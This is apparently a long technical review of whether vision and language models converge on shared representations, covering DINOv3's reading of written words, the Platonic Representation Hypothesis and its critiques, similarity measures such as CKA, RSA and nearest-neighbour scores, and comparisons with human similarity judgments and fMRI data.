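The two DINOv3 models found capitals about as often as CLIP-B, even though only CLIP was trained with captions. They also grouped nouns by category and brands by industry about as well as CLIP-B did. But they did poorly on synonyms, where all the image models were far behind the text model.

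Related words sometimes share letters, so a model could appear to capture meaning when it is only responding to spelling. Even the untrained network found a third of the look-alikes. The researchers therefore checked that pairs such as countries and capitals shared hardly more letters than random pairs of the same length. They also sorted the nouns into four groups by spelling, with every category equally common in each group. Within these groups, the two large DINOv3 models still placed nouns of the same category together more often than the untrained network did.

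DINOv3-7B usually places a word closer to one with similar spelling than to a synonym. In a test of 150 words, each compared with a synonym and a look-alike (such as "torch" with "flashlight" and "touch"), it placed the synonym closer in only 17 cases, while the text model did so in 124.

In DINOv3-H, the written words also matched pictures of the things they name. The researchers compared 200 class names from ImageNet with the average representation of the photographs in each of its 1,000 classes. For more than half the names, the closest class was the right one. The match was almost as strong when they used only photographs without detectable writing, so it doesn't depend on photographs that contain the class name. DINOv3-7B did only about half as well, even though DINOv3-H had learned from its outputs, and the researchers cannot explain the gap.

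The researchers also tested whether the models could combine words they knew individually. They printed two clues together, such as "input" and "sound", which jointly suggest a microphone. Only CLIP-B clearly used both. The DINOv3 models responded to the more specific clue, but there was no evidence that "input" helped them tell a microphone from a speaker.

### Writing inside photographs

DINOv3 was trained on images without accompanying captions or labels. The images came mainly from public Instagram posts, which can contain signs, packaging, posters and text added by users. The word "tiger" printed below a tiger in a photograph serves as a label, and a travel poster that reads "Berlin, Germany" relates the two names much as a sentence does. Training on images alone can therefore still expose a model to text within the images.

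Gjølbye and colleagues do not know whether the network learned word meanings from the objects around each word, as when "Porsche" appears on a car, or from other words in the same image. In the second case, the network would be learning from co-occurrence, much as word2vec does.

One of their results suggests that the image-only models learned more from the surrounding objects than from writing in the images. DINOv3-7B found synonyms for 17 of 75 concrete words but only 5 of 75 abstract ones, and DINOv3-H found them for 14 and 3. CLIP-B did about equally well on both kinds, and the text model did better on the abstract words. If the writing in the images worked like ordinary text, the image-only models should not have had so much more trouble with abstract words. But the numbers are small, and the link between a country and its capital is hard to see in a photograph without writing, so both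 sources may contribute.

Training on images that contain text is also not enough to produce these meanings. Web-DINO-1B, a billion-parameter model from Fan and colleagues' experiments on web images, did no better than the untrained network on capitals or categories, although about half of those images contained text. The DINOv3 models differ from it in training images, training method and size, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters. Retraining DINOv3 on the same images with all the text blurred would test the effect of text more directly.

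### A thing and its name in CLIP

CLIP is the best-known vision model that connects things with their written names. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept whether it appears in a photograph, a drawing or writing. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) compares these multimodal neurons to some human neurons, which also fire for photographs, drawings and written names of the same thing.

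A model can make errors when it represents a thing and its name alike. Goh and colleagues showed that a handwritten label stuck to an object can make CLIP classify the object as the thing named on the label. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes later work that traced this weakness to attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder, in models of different sizes.

The training data is a plausible cause. According to *Summarization of Multimodal Presentations with Vision-Language Models* (2025), Materzyńska and colleagues suggested that CLIP connects written and visual concepts because signs and labels often appear next to the things they name. Captions may strengthen the connection, because if the word "bakery" appears on a shop sign and in the caption, reading the sign is an easy way to match the image to the caption.

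However, Materzyńska and colleagues also showed that written and visual concepts in CLIP can be separated. *Dyslexify* (2025) uses attention patterns to identify the attention heads that process writing, as a defence against misleading written labels. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) finds that this approach becomes noisier in deeper models. It instead locates the heads by their effect on the output, without labelled examples. CLIP thus seems to process writing partly in separate components before combining it with the rest of the image.

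In DINOv3-H, as in CLIP-B, the match between a written class name and photographs of that class was weak through most of the network and rose sharply only in the last few layers. Misleading written labels can change how CLIP classifies a picture, but the evidence for DINOv3 comes only from comparing representations. Gjølbye and colleagues did not test whether a written word can change how a system built on DINOv3 behaves.

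## Similarity between the representations of vision and language models

DINOv3-H places the written name of a thing near photographs of it, but its training images contained writing. Researchers can also give photographs to a vision model and captions of the same photographs to a language model, then check whether the two models arrange the items similarly. If they do, the models' representations may depend less on the type of data than on what the data describes.

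### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only through the shadows it casts on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and capable models would recover the world behind them.

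Huh and colleagues give three possible causes of this similarity. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so varied training leaves fewer representations a network can use. Park's city networks supported this for a second task, but not for a third. Larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to find the best solution, if one exists. Finally, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger networks.

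They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. After ideal training, the inner product of two observations' vectors is

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where c is a constant and the logarithm is the same measure of co-occurrence that word2vec approximates. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences. An image network and a text network then learn the same table of similarities.

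*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this one-to-one assumption already makes the table identical for every type of input. Real pictures and sentences don't match one-to-one. Huh and colleagues themselves note that no description fully conveys a solar eclipse and no photograph clearly shows "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information two inputs share may limit how far models can agree.

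### Counting shared neighbours

Their main measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item i, one finds its k closest items in model a and its k closest in model b. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^a(i)\cap N_k^b(i)|}{k}$$

Here n is the number of items, and N with a superscript is a model's list of neighbours. The score is 1 when the lists are identical and averages k/(n − 1) when the models are unrelated.

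For example, take captioned photographs of a running collie, a sitting poodle, a red bus and a blue car. With k = 1, both models pair the two dogs and the two vehicles, so the score is 1. Now add a sitting collie, a running poodle, a blue bus and a red car. Suppose the vision model gives more weight to pose and colour, while the language model gives more weight to breed and vehicle type.

| Photographs | k | Nearest to the running collie in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Score for all items |
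|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Sitting poodle | Sitting poodle | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | Running poodle | Sitting collie | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | Running poodle, sitting collie | Sitting collie, running poodle | 1 |

Every row compares the same models. With only four photographs, the score can't show that the models organise dogs differently, because each dog has only one other dog to pair with. Doubling both k and the number of photographs hides the difference again.

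Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks shared more neighbours with each other than weaker models did. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, using k = 10. The better a language model predicted text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. The highest score was only about 0.16, though chance was about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

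CLIP's image encoders, which had learned from captions, scored higher than the other vision models. The CLIP encoders' scores fell after further training on ImageNet labels. This fits the theory that classification does not reward a network for keeping relations between classes, but the new training images could also have contributed to the drop.

### More pictures to choose from

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) say in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the Wikipedia test resembles the first row of the example. They kept the same 1,024 pictures as queries but searched for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million captioned images. They used DINOv2 as the vision model and a three-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA as the language model.

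| Pictures to choose from | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is now less than one in a million. But it means fewer than one neighbour in a hundred is the same in both models. Many of the remaining matches in the large collections were near-copies of the query that the researchers had failed to remove.

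Pairs of models with the same type of input, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder or two sizes of OpenLLaMA, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. The score can therefore stay high in a large collection when two models organise the items similarly.

When the researchers set k, the number of neighbours compared, to 1% of the collection, the score for vision and language models stayed about the same regardless of the collection's size. The original test also measured this broader agreement, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%. With a million pictures, better language models still shared clearly more neighbours with DINOv2 than weaker ones did when k was 1% of the collection, but not when k was 10.

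Even on the original test, the trend has weakened for newer language models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 of them and found that similarity to DINOv2 did not keep rising with performance on reasoning and knowledge questions at the rate that Huh and colleagues' results would predict. The trend partly continued when the researchers ranked models by how well they predicted text. Koepke and colleagues did not scale up the vision and language models together, so better vision models might still extend the trend.

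### Agreement on broad categories

Koepke and colleagues next used ImageNet photographs with captions of up to 500 words written by Gemini. As a ceiling, they took the agreement between two vision models shown the same photographs. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of this ceiling when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA.

The gap is consistent with CKA's emphasis on broad categories. In the example with eight photographs, suppose both models give the difference between dogs and vehicles a weight of 3, and each gives a weight of 2 to the detail it emphasizes and 1 to the other. Their CKA is then 0.95, even though no photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both models.

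RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 when their representations were rebuilt from only the three strongest eigenmodes, and fell to 0.55 with all the modes. Adding the weaker modes barely reduced the agreement between two vision models or two language models, so those modes were not just noise.

The theories of linear networks and word embeddings suggest that images and text both produce a strong mode separating dogs from vehicles, because the two differ in many visible features and appear with very different words. The weaker modes depend more on what each kind of data records. Photographs vary in pose, lighting and viewpoint, which captions often leave out, while text can separate things by name, use or history, which may not be visible. In one of Koepke and colleagues' examples, the vision model finds a car in the same pose as the query, while the language model finds a caption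 about the same model of car.

However, agreement can be higher for finer distinctions. Within single ImageNet classes, RSA between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the ceiling, which is higher than the overall figure. The overall score hardly measures distinctions within a class, because with 15 photographs from each of 1,000 classes, only about one pair in a thousand comes from the same class. The other pairs are individual photographs of different things, such as one particular dog and one particular bus.

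When the researchers averaged over the photographs in each class, RSA between vision and language models rose to 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Vision and language models are therefore fairly similar in how they relate classes on average and in the order within a class. They differ most in how they relate individual photographs of different things.

### Calibrating the scores

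Large models can also appear similar when their representations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes this to the models' width and depth.

Wider networks, which have more units per layer, tend to have higher CKA scores even when they are unrelated. If two unrelated networks each have d units that vary independently, their expected CKA on n items is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.8 for 4,096 units and 1,024 items. The units of real networks are correlated, which usually makes this effect smaller. The nearest-neighbour score expected by chance depends only on the number of neighbours, k, and the number of items, n.

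Greater depth can inflate the measured similarity between two models, because researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match is more likely to be high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to the right pictures. They repeat the full search for the best pair of layers after each shuffle, and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

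$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For instance, if the original score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the calibrated score is 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the Wikipedia test. The correlation between CKA and language ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between items. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

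Koepke and colleagues agree that the neighbour score survives calibration on the small test, but when they applied the same correction to larger collections, the score still fell. Their main disagreement with Gröger and colleagues is over whether the agreement between models is "local". Ten neighbours out of 1,024 can include many loosely related pictures, so the agreement is probably on broad categories.

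The two studies' CKA results are compatible because calibrated CKA can be high without rising much as models improve. Gröger and colleagues measured whether CKA rises with language ability, while Koepke and colleagues measured how high CKA is.

### Which items are linked, and how far apart

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that the contrast between local and global agreement mixes up two questions. The nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items go together, while CKA also depends on how similar they are. Separating the questions required a global measure that ignores distances.

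Two models' representations can be compared by building a minimum spanning tree for each, which is the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that the two trees have in common. This score generally rose with model size, even after calibration. Across the 204 pairs of models, it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the nearest-neighbour score.

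They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_a - \log d_b|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here d_a and d_b are the lengths of a link in the two models after rescaling, and τ now sets how much difference to tolerate. If a link is 10% longer in one model than in the other, its weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 and 0.39 at τ = 0.1. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained.

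| Tolerance τ | Nearest neighbours (%) | Spanning tree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| 0.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

A stricter rule lowers the score of every imperfect match, so some decline is inevitable. More importantly, the tendency of larger models to agree more also weakened as the rule became stricter. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are linked, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

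The spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, which helps explain why the two scores are so closely correlated. You et al. also used the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, so the small sample may affect the tree score as much as the neighbour score. With millions of pictures, the tree's links would be much shorter, and the results of Koepke et al. suggest that fewer would match.

### Directions tied to words

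Another approach compares directions instead of positions. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, calculated a direction for each word in each model. Adding it to a layer's activations increases the model's tendency to produce that word. In a language model, the direction for word t at layer ℓ is

$$v_t = J_\ell^{\top} u_t$$

where u_t is the vector that the final layer uses to score the word, and J_ℓ is a matrix that records how changes at layer ℓ affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. For an image classifier, class scores take the place of words.

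Murphy and Brostow fitted a single rotation (possibly with a reflection) to map the directions of some words in one model to their directions in another, then tested it on other words. Between language models, the rotation transferred the effects of a word's direction 92% as well as the best unrestricted linear map did.

They also compared 23 language models with 19 image classifiers trained only on ImageNet labels. On average, adding a language model's rotated direction for a new class raised the odds of that class about twentyfold relative to the others. Transfer from image classifiers to language models worked about equally well, and the effect was positive for all 437 pairs of models.

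However, on a logarithmic scale, the transferred direction had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. When the transfer ran the other way, it had 20%. About two-thirds of the effect in the classifiers also applied to sibling classes, so the transferred direction for one breed of dog would mostly push a classifier towards dogs in general. This again suggests that the representations are more similar for broad categories than for finer ones.

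Even a vision model trained only to label photographs can arrange classes in a pattern that partly matches a language model's, probably because of similarities between the photographs.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 did not match language models in this way, even though DINOv2's representations of pictures partly match language models' representations of captions. The DINO models do not produce words or class names, so the researchers had to add a linear classifier to obtain directions for classes. This kind of match may therefore require training a network to produce words or class names.

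The effect was stronger in Qwen3-VL, which learned from paired images and text. In one test, the researchers added directions from four language models to one half of a picture of two dogs, and 92% of the time Qwen3-VL reported a new object, such as an elephant, in only that half.

This match up to a rotation need not contradict You and colleagues' finding that distances match poorly, even though a rotation leaves every distance unchanged. The match is only approximate, and it concerns directions tied to words rather than the positions of individual pictures and captions.

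Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, also found better agreement for categories than for individual items. They compared the step from one item to another, such as dog to cat, in 25 vision models and 19 language models. After a rotation, the average cosine between a vision model's step and a language model's step was 0.49 for averaged concepts and 0.31 for individual captioned photographs. Untrained networks scored close to zero.

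Training with captions made little difference in one of their comparisons. Llama's agreement was 0.31 with both a DINO model and a CLIP model, but Huh and colleagues had found an advantage for CLIP using the neighbour score.

### Missing description or different organisation

A language model receives only what a caption mentions, so missing information could explain why it arranges pictures differently from a vision model. Huh and colleagues tested this by shortening detailed captions, and found that language models' representations of the longer versions matched vision models' representations better.

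Koepke and colleagues extended the test to much longer captions. On the Wikipedia pictures, RSA between vision and language models rose from 0.48 to 0.64 as Gemini's captions became longer, but levelled off at about 250 words. On ImageNet, agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Different language models agreed closely with each other however long Gemini's captions were. The researchers also wrote new captions of about 500 words for a million Wikipedia pictures. This raised the neighbour scores, but they still fell as the collection grew.

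Koepke and colleagues conclude that missing detail limits agreement between vision and language models when captions are short, while differences in how the models organise information limit it when captions are long. Agreement improves with caption length, which supports the first claim, but the second is less certain. Language models can represent a caption similarly even if it leaves out something a vision model responds to, such as the exact texture of fur. Gemini's captions may also include similar kinds of detail whatever their length, in which case longer captions would still omit such details.

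A stronger test would be to generate new pictures from the long captions and give both the new and original pictures to the same vision model. If the model arranged the two sets similarly, the captions would contain most of the information it uses, and the remaining gap between the vision and language models' representations would come from how language models organise that information.

Training experiments provide evidence that the organisation of training data matters. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) studies networks that learn to give related inputs similar vectors. It proves that, in an idealised setting, an image network and a text network learn the same arrangement of vectors, up to a rotation, if their training pairs connect the same states of the world. This is because each network learns the strongest eigenmodes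 of the graph formed by its training pairs, so networks with the same graph learn the same modes.

The test used Flickr photographs with five captions each. It compared text networks with an image network trained separately on the photographs. The text networks had nearly the same design and learned from the same captions, but in different ways. The scores use k = 10 among 1,000 test pairs, so chance would give 0.01.

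| How the text network used the captions | Neighbour score |
|---|---|
| Matched different captions of the same photograph | 0.062 |
| Matched parts of one caption | 0.047 |
| Predicted the next word in one caption | 0.042 |
| Predicted the next word in two joined captions of the same photograph | 0.043 |

The best network learned which captions describe the same scene, a relation that no single caption states. Two captions of a photograph usually differ in wording, so matching them rewards a network for representing the scene instead of the phrasing. The last row shows that a network trained on next-word prediction made little use of this relation, even though the data included it.

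A network with 109 million parameters, trained on text describing 940 million web images, scored 0.184 on the Wikipedia test. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with about 660 times as many parameters, scored 0.154. An AI model that could see the images wrote two of the three texts for each image, and the details it chose may have made the text better suited to matching pictures. But the training method also made a difference. In a smaller comparison where both methods used the same text of this kind, a network trained to match descriptions scored 0.108 and one trained to predict the next word scored 0.071.

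These scores come from small collections, so they don't show that matching captions closes the gap in finer detail.

### Nouns, verbs and word order

Even if detailed captions improve the agreement between vision and language models, the relations they state may not be the reason. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) edited captions and measured how well a linear model could predict the language model's activations from the vision model's, and the reverse. When predicting language from vision, keeping only the nouns reduced the match moderately, and keeping both nouns and verbs gave a similar result. Scrambling all the words reduced it much more. None of these edits significantly reduced the match when predicting vision from language.

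Much of the measured agreement seems to depend on which things a caption names. Replacing a caption with a list of its nouns reduced agreement less than scrambling its words did, even though the list also omits relations such as who is chasing whom. The large drop from scrambling may instead occur because scrambled sentences are difficult for a language model to process.

Averaging the representations of several captions for the same picture also improved the match, with gains up to about ten captions. Averaging could help either by adding details that a single caption leaves out or by cancelling out differences in wording, so this result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

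He and colleagues argue that the agreement includes fine distinctions. When people preferred one of two images generated for the same prompt, the preferred images matched the prompts better. This does not directly contradict Koepke and colleagues, because a fitted linear model can stretch some directions and ignore others, and so can match representations that have different neighbours. The preferred images may also just have shown more of what the prompts described.

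The caption-length result suggests that adding more description to a caption eventually stops making a trained language model's representations more similar to a vision model's. Koepke and colleagues changed only the text given to models that were already trained, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from training on those captions and is limited evidence about relation-rich training data. The experiments of Balestriero and LeCun suggest that relations between descriptions can change how a network organises scenes, provided that the training method uses those relations.

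### Shared training sources

The agreement on broad categories could also come from overlap in the internet data used to train vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues say such overlap would lead one to expect this agreement. Websites often publish photographs and text about the same subjects, and people choose both what to photograph and what to write about. A vision model and a language model can therefore learn about the same selection of subjects even if their training data has no files in common.

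Calibrating by shuffling the captions does not rule this out, because it tests whether the agreement depends on matching pictures with the right captions, not why the matching pairs are similar. The choice of test items also matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because representations also depend on the data given to the models during the test.

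Shared architecture is another possible cause, at least among language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained models were. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared patterns in the data, rather than to a common model of reality. Architecture is a weaker explanation for the similarity between vision and language models, because the untrained networks that Shang and colleagues compared showed almost no agreement on directions.

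Researchers could train a vision model and a language model on independently selected material to test whether their similarities come from shared sources or from the world that both kinds of data describe. For example, the images could come from cameras that take pictures at random times and places, and the text from books written before photography. If the models still represented broad categories in similar ways, overlapping web pages could not be the reason. But some of the same human habits of selection would still affect both sources, since people decide where to put cameras and what to write in books.

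## Comparisons with human similarity judgments and brain activity

Even when a vision model and a language model arrange photographs similarly, their arrangements can differ from people's. To compare a network with people, researchers either collect similarity judgments, for example by asking people which of three pictures is the odd one out, or record brain activity while people look at pictures. They can then use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare either kind of data with the network's representations.

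Much of the brain data comes from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Eight people each looked at thousands of COCO photographs while a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner tracked blood flow, a sign of activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Their only task was to report whether they had seen each photograph before.

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) reported early controlled comparisons among 224 models. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) summarises this line of work as showing that a network's training data matters more than its training objective for predicting brain activity. Fang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about CLIP's robustness. Two newer sets of experiments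 keep the images fixed and find that the training target matters too, but they differ greatly on which targets work best.

### Captions against category labels

Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, trained two kinds of network on the same 48,236 COCO photographs, none of which appeared in the brain experiment. One kind learned to predict which of COCO's object categories were present in a photograph. The other learned to predict a caption vector, the average of the language model MPNet's outputs for the photograph's five captions. Both kinds had the same ten-layer design and the same random starting weights, and the researchers trained ten copies of each.

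The caption-trained networks matched brain activity better across a wide range of higher visual areas, and this also held for a ResNet-50. Predicting captions preserved the category information and added to it. A linear model could decode object categories about as well from the caption-trained networks as from the category-trained ones, but it decoded caption vectors less well from the category-trained networks.

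Doerig and colleagues also compared the caption-trained networks with 13 other models, including CLIP and a model trained on 914 million images. The caption-trained networks matched brain activity significantly better than the other models in all three large visual regions tested, except that one model was not significantly worse in one region. They were trained on far fewer images, although MPNet was trained on a great deal of text.

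Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, tested the same networks against the judgments of 63 people. The participants arranged 100 photographs on a computer screen, dragging similar scenes close together. In another session they did the same with 100 captions of those scenes. The captions appeared as asterisks until the cursor moved over them.

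Averaged over all participants, the distances between photographs and the distances between captions had a rank correlation of 0.78, but the correlation between pairs of individuals was only 0.16. The arrangements also predicted the brain activity of the eight people in the scanner, with correlations of up to 0.36 for photographs and 0.35 for captions. Caption arrangements still predicted brain activity when the researchers used only those made by people who had not yet seen the photographs.

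Simkova and colleagues compared people with the networks by finding the weighted mixture of participants' arrangements that best fitted each network, then testing it on other scenes. From the fourth layer onwards, the mixtures matched the caption-trained networks better than the category-trained ones, whether people had arranged photographs or captions. The caption-trained networks were also a better match than DINOv2 and AlexNet, an older image classifier.

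These comparisons are well matched, but they do not isolate the effect of the relations that captions state, because captions also name things outside COCO's categories. The caption vectors also reflect similarities between categories, which a plain list of categories does not. Training a third network to predict MPNet's vector for the list of category names would show how much of the advantage comes from these similarities alone.

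### Which parts of a caption match the brain

Doerig and colleagues used a different language model in a 2022 preprint of this work, *Semantic scene descriptions as an objective of human vision*. They suggested there that captions probably had an advantage because their verbs and prepositions express relationships between objects. Controls in their 2025 paper test this idea by comparing language-model vectors directly with brain activity, without training an image network.

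MPNet's vectors for lists of category names matched brain activity better than plain yes-or-no lists in most regions, and its vectors for whole captions matched better still. The caption vectors also did better than vectors for lists of the captions' nouns or verbs almost everywhere. They did better than the average of separate vectors for each word too, so the match improves when the language model processes the words together.

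That gain does not seem to depend on grammar. When the researchers scrambled the words of each caption, MPNet's vectors had a correlation of 0.91 with the originals and matched brain activity about equally well. Prepositions, adjectives and adverbs on their own matched it very poorly. The scrambling test is limited because a language model can often recover the meaning of a simple caption from its jumbled words. If the words are "car", "driving" and "road", only one arrangement makes sense. Captions such as "a dog chases a man" would be a harder test.

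*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* supports a similar interpretation. Across language models, the match with the brain at the first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words, correlated at 0.97 with the match reached in later layers. The study concludes that much of the match comes from the meanings of individual words, represented more like a bag of concepts than a parsed sentence.

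Conwell, McMahon and colleagues report in *Monkey See, Model Knew* that language models accurately predict visual responses in non-human primates too, so the match does not require a brain that uses language either. It may instead arise because language models and visual systems both reflect which kinds of things resemble each other or occur together.

Bavaresco and colleagues varied the captions and the language models separately. For each of 906 photographs from the brain experiment, they used one human caption and captions from five AI models that could see the photograph. Five language models trained only on text turned the captions into vectors. The researchers tested the vectors with RSA and an encoding model, a linear model fitted to predict the activity of each voxel. The table gives estimated correlations for captions processed by Qwen3 Embedding, in brain regions that respond strongly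 to bodies, faces or places.

| Region | Encoding, human captions | Encoding, best machine captions | RSA, human captions | RSA, captions by the AI model Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Faces | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Places | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.14 | Lower than human captions |

Longer captions tended to predict activity better, but length was not the only factor. Captions by the AI model Phi-4 were about 11 words long, like the human ones, but did slightly better in the encoding test. Bavaresco and colleagues suspect that the human captions, written by crowd workers, were less fluent. Averaging the vectors of five human captions, as Doerig and colleagues had done, raised the encoding scores to about the level of a single machine caption.

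The choice of language model had a more consistent effect. Models trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors did better than models trained only to predict the next word. MPNet is in the first group, and its training included matching different captions of the same COCO scene. The targets in the experiments by Doerig and colleagues therefore also reflected which captions describe the same scene. This relation also helped text networks match image networks in Balestriero and LeCun's work.

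The best caption vectors also matched people's arrangements of 100 photographs more closely than any of six vision networks did, including networks trained on captions, on labels and on images alone. AI models generated the captions from the photographs, so this result is not evidence about what networks can learn from text alone.

### Eight broad classes

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, found that replacing ImageNet's 1,000 categories with a few broad classes made networks more human-like, even though such labels are much simpler than rich captions.

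They obtained the classes from a source network that had already learned to represent images. First they found the directions along which its representations of the ImageNet photographs varied most. Then they split the photographs at the median of each direction, so that half lay on either side. With n directions this gives 2ⁿ classes. If z_j is a photograph's position along direction j and m_j is the median, its class number is

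$$y=\sum_{j=1}^{n}2^{\,n-j}\,b_j,\qquad b_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z_j>m_j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Three directions, for example, give eight classes, numbered 0 to 7. A photograph above the median on the first and third directions but not the second has the values 1, 0, 1, which read as binary put it in class 5. When the directions came from CLIP, the first separated natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second separated big cats from fruit on branches.

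Mehta and Bonner then trained new networks from random weights to predict these class numbers from the photographs, using between 2 and 64 classes. They also trained matching networks on the usual 1,000 categories, keeping the photographs and training settings the same within each design. A label for one of eight classes carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 for one of 1,000 categories.

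Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched activity in high-level visual areas as well as or better than networks trained on 1,000. This was true for the people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and for two macaque monkeys with electrodes in their visual cortex. Training made little difference in early visual areas, which respond to simpler features such as edges, and in the monkeys an untrained network matched these areas best.

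The difference was larger for similarity judgments. THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 kinds of object, comes with about 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. For 82% of the objects, the network trained on eight classes from CLIP agreed with these judgments better than the 1,000-category network did. It also scored higher than every ready-made model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. But the ready-made models differed from it in many ways, and Mehta and Bonner did not test whether the differences in score were statistically significant.

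Training on just 10,000 photographs with broad labels from CLIP, about 1% of the training set, produced a better match with human similarity judgments than training on the full set with 1,000 categories. Broad labels also had an advantage over the 1,000 categories in a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a newer convolutional network, though the researchers trained only one copy of each per set of labels.

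Training on few classes is not enough by itself to make a network match brain activity well. As a control, Mehta and Bonner applied the same splitting method to the raw pixels of shrunken photographs, which produced classes that reflected features such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these classes matched high-level visual areas less well than an untrained network did.

### Do the broad classes depend on CLIP?

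CLIP's training included captions, so labels taken from it could pass on some of what it learned from language. This could happen even though each label carries few bits, because CLIP's knowledge determined which photographs belong together. This makes the result with 10,000 photographs especially hard to interpret.

Mehta and Bonner therefore repeated the experiment with labels from other sources. The table compares the results with training on 1,000 categories.

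| Source of the broad labels | Match with high-level visual cortex in people | Match with similarity judgments |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | As good or better | Better with 2 to 64 classes |
| AlexNet or a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet labels | As good or better | Better with 2 to 64 classes |
| DINOv3, trained on images alone | As good or better | Better from 8 classes |
| Eight hand-made classes | About as good | Better |
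| WordNet categories | Better only with 57 classes | Better from 10 classes |

For the first three rows, the visual cortex result describes only what the networks achieved with enough classes.

The hand-made classes combine three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A language model assigned each ImageNet category to a class based on its name, and the researchers checked the assignments. Networks trained on these classes scored slightly lower than those trained on eight classes from CLIP, so CLIP's labels help a little but are not essential.

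The AlexNet labels are more informative about whether broad classes require language, because the hand-made and WordNet labels rely on concepts that people express in words. AlexNet had learned only from ImageNet photographs and their 1,000 category names, yet broad classes derived from its representations made a new network more human-like. When Mehta and Bonner plotted four of these classes, the classes overlapped in AlexNet's representations but were clearly separate in the new network's. A label-trained network can therefore contain broad groups without organising its representations mainly around them, which fits Malashin and colleagues' finding that broad categories partly fade as a classifier trains.

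Broad labels contain less information about each photograph than the 1,000 category names do, but they group categories together. Under the hand-made scheme, a photograph's category determines its broad class, so the broad label adds only this grouping. The experiment is thus a rare case in which a network becomes more like people when trained on fewer, less informative labels that group categories together.

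Mehta and Bonner reduced both networks' representations to their strongest directions. With three or more directions, the coarsely trained network still matched people better than the one trained on 1,000 categories, so it is not just a simplified copy of that network. Reducing CLIP's representations in the same way would show whether its broad directions match people as well as the network trained on them does.

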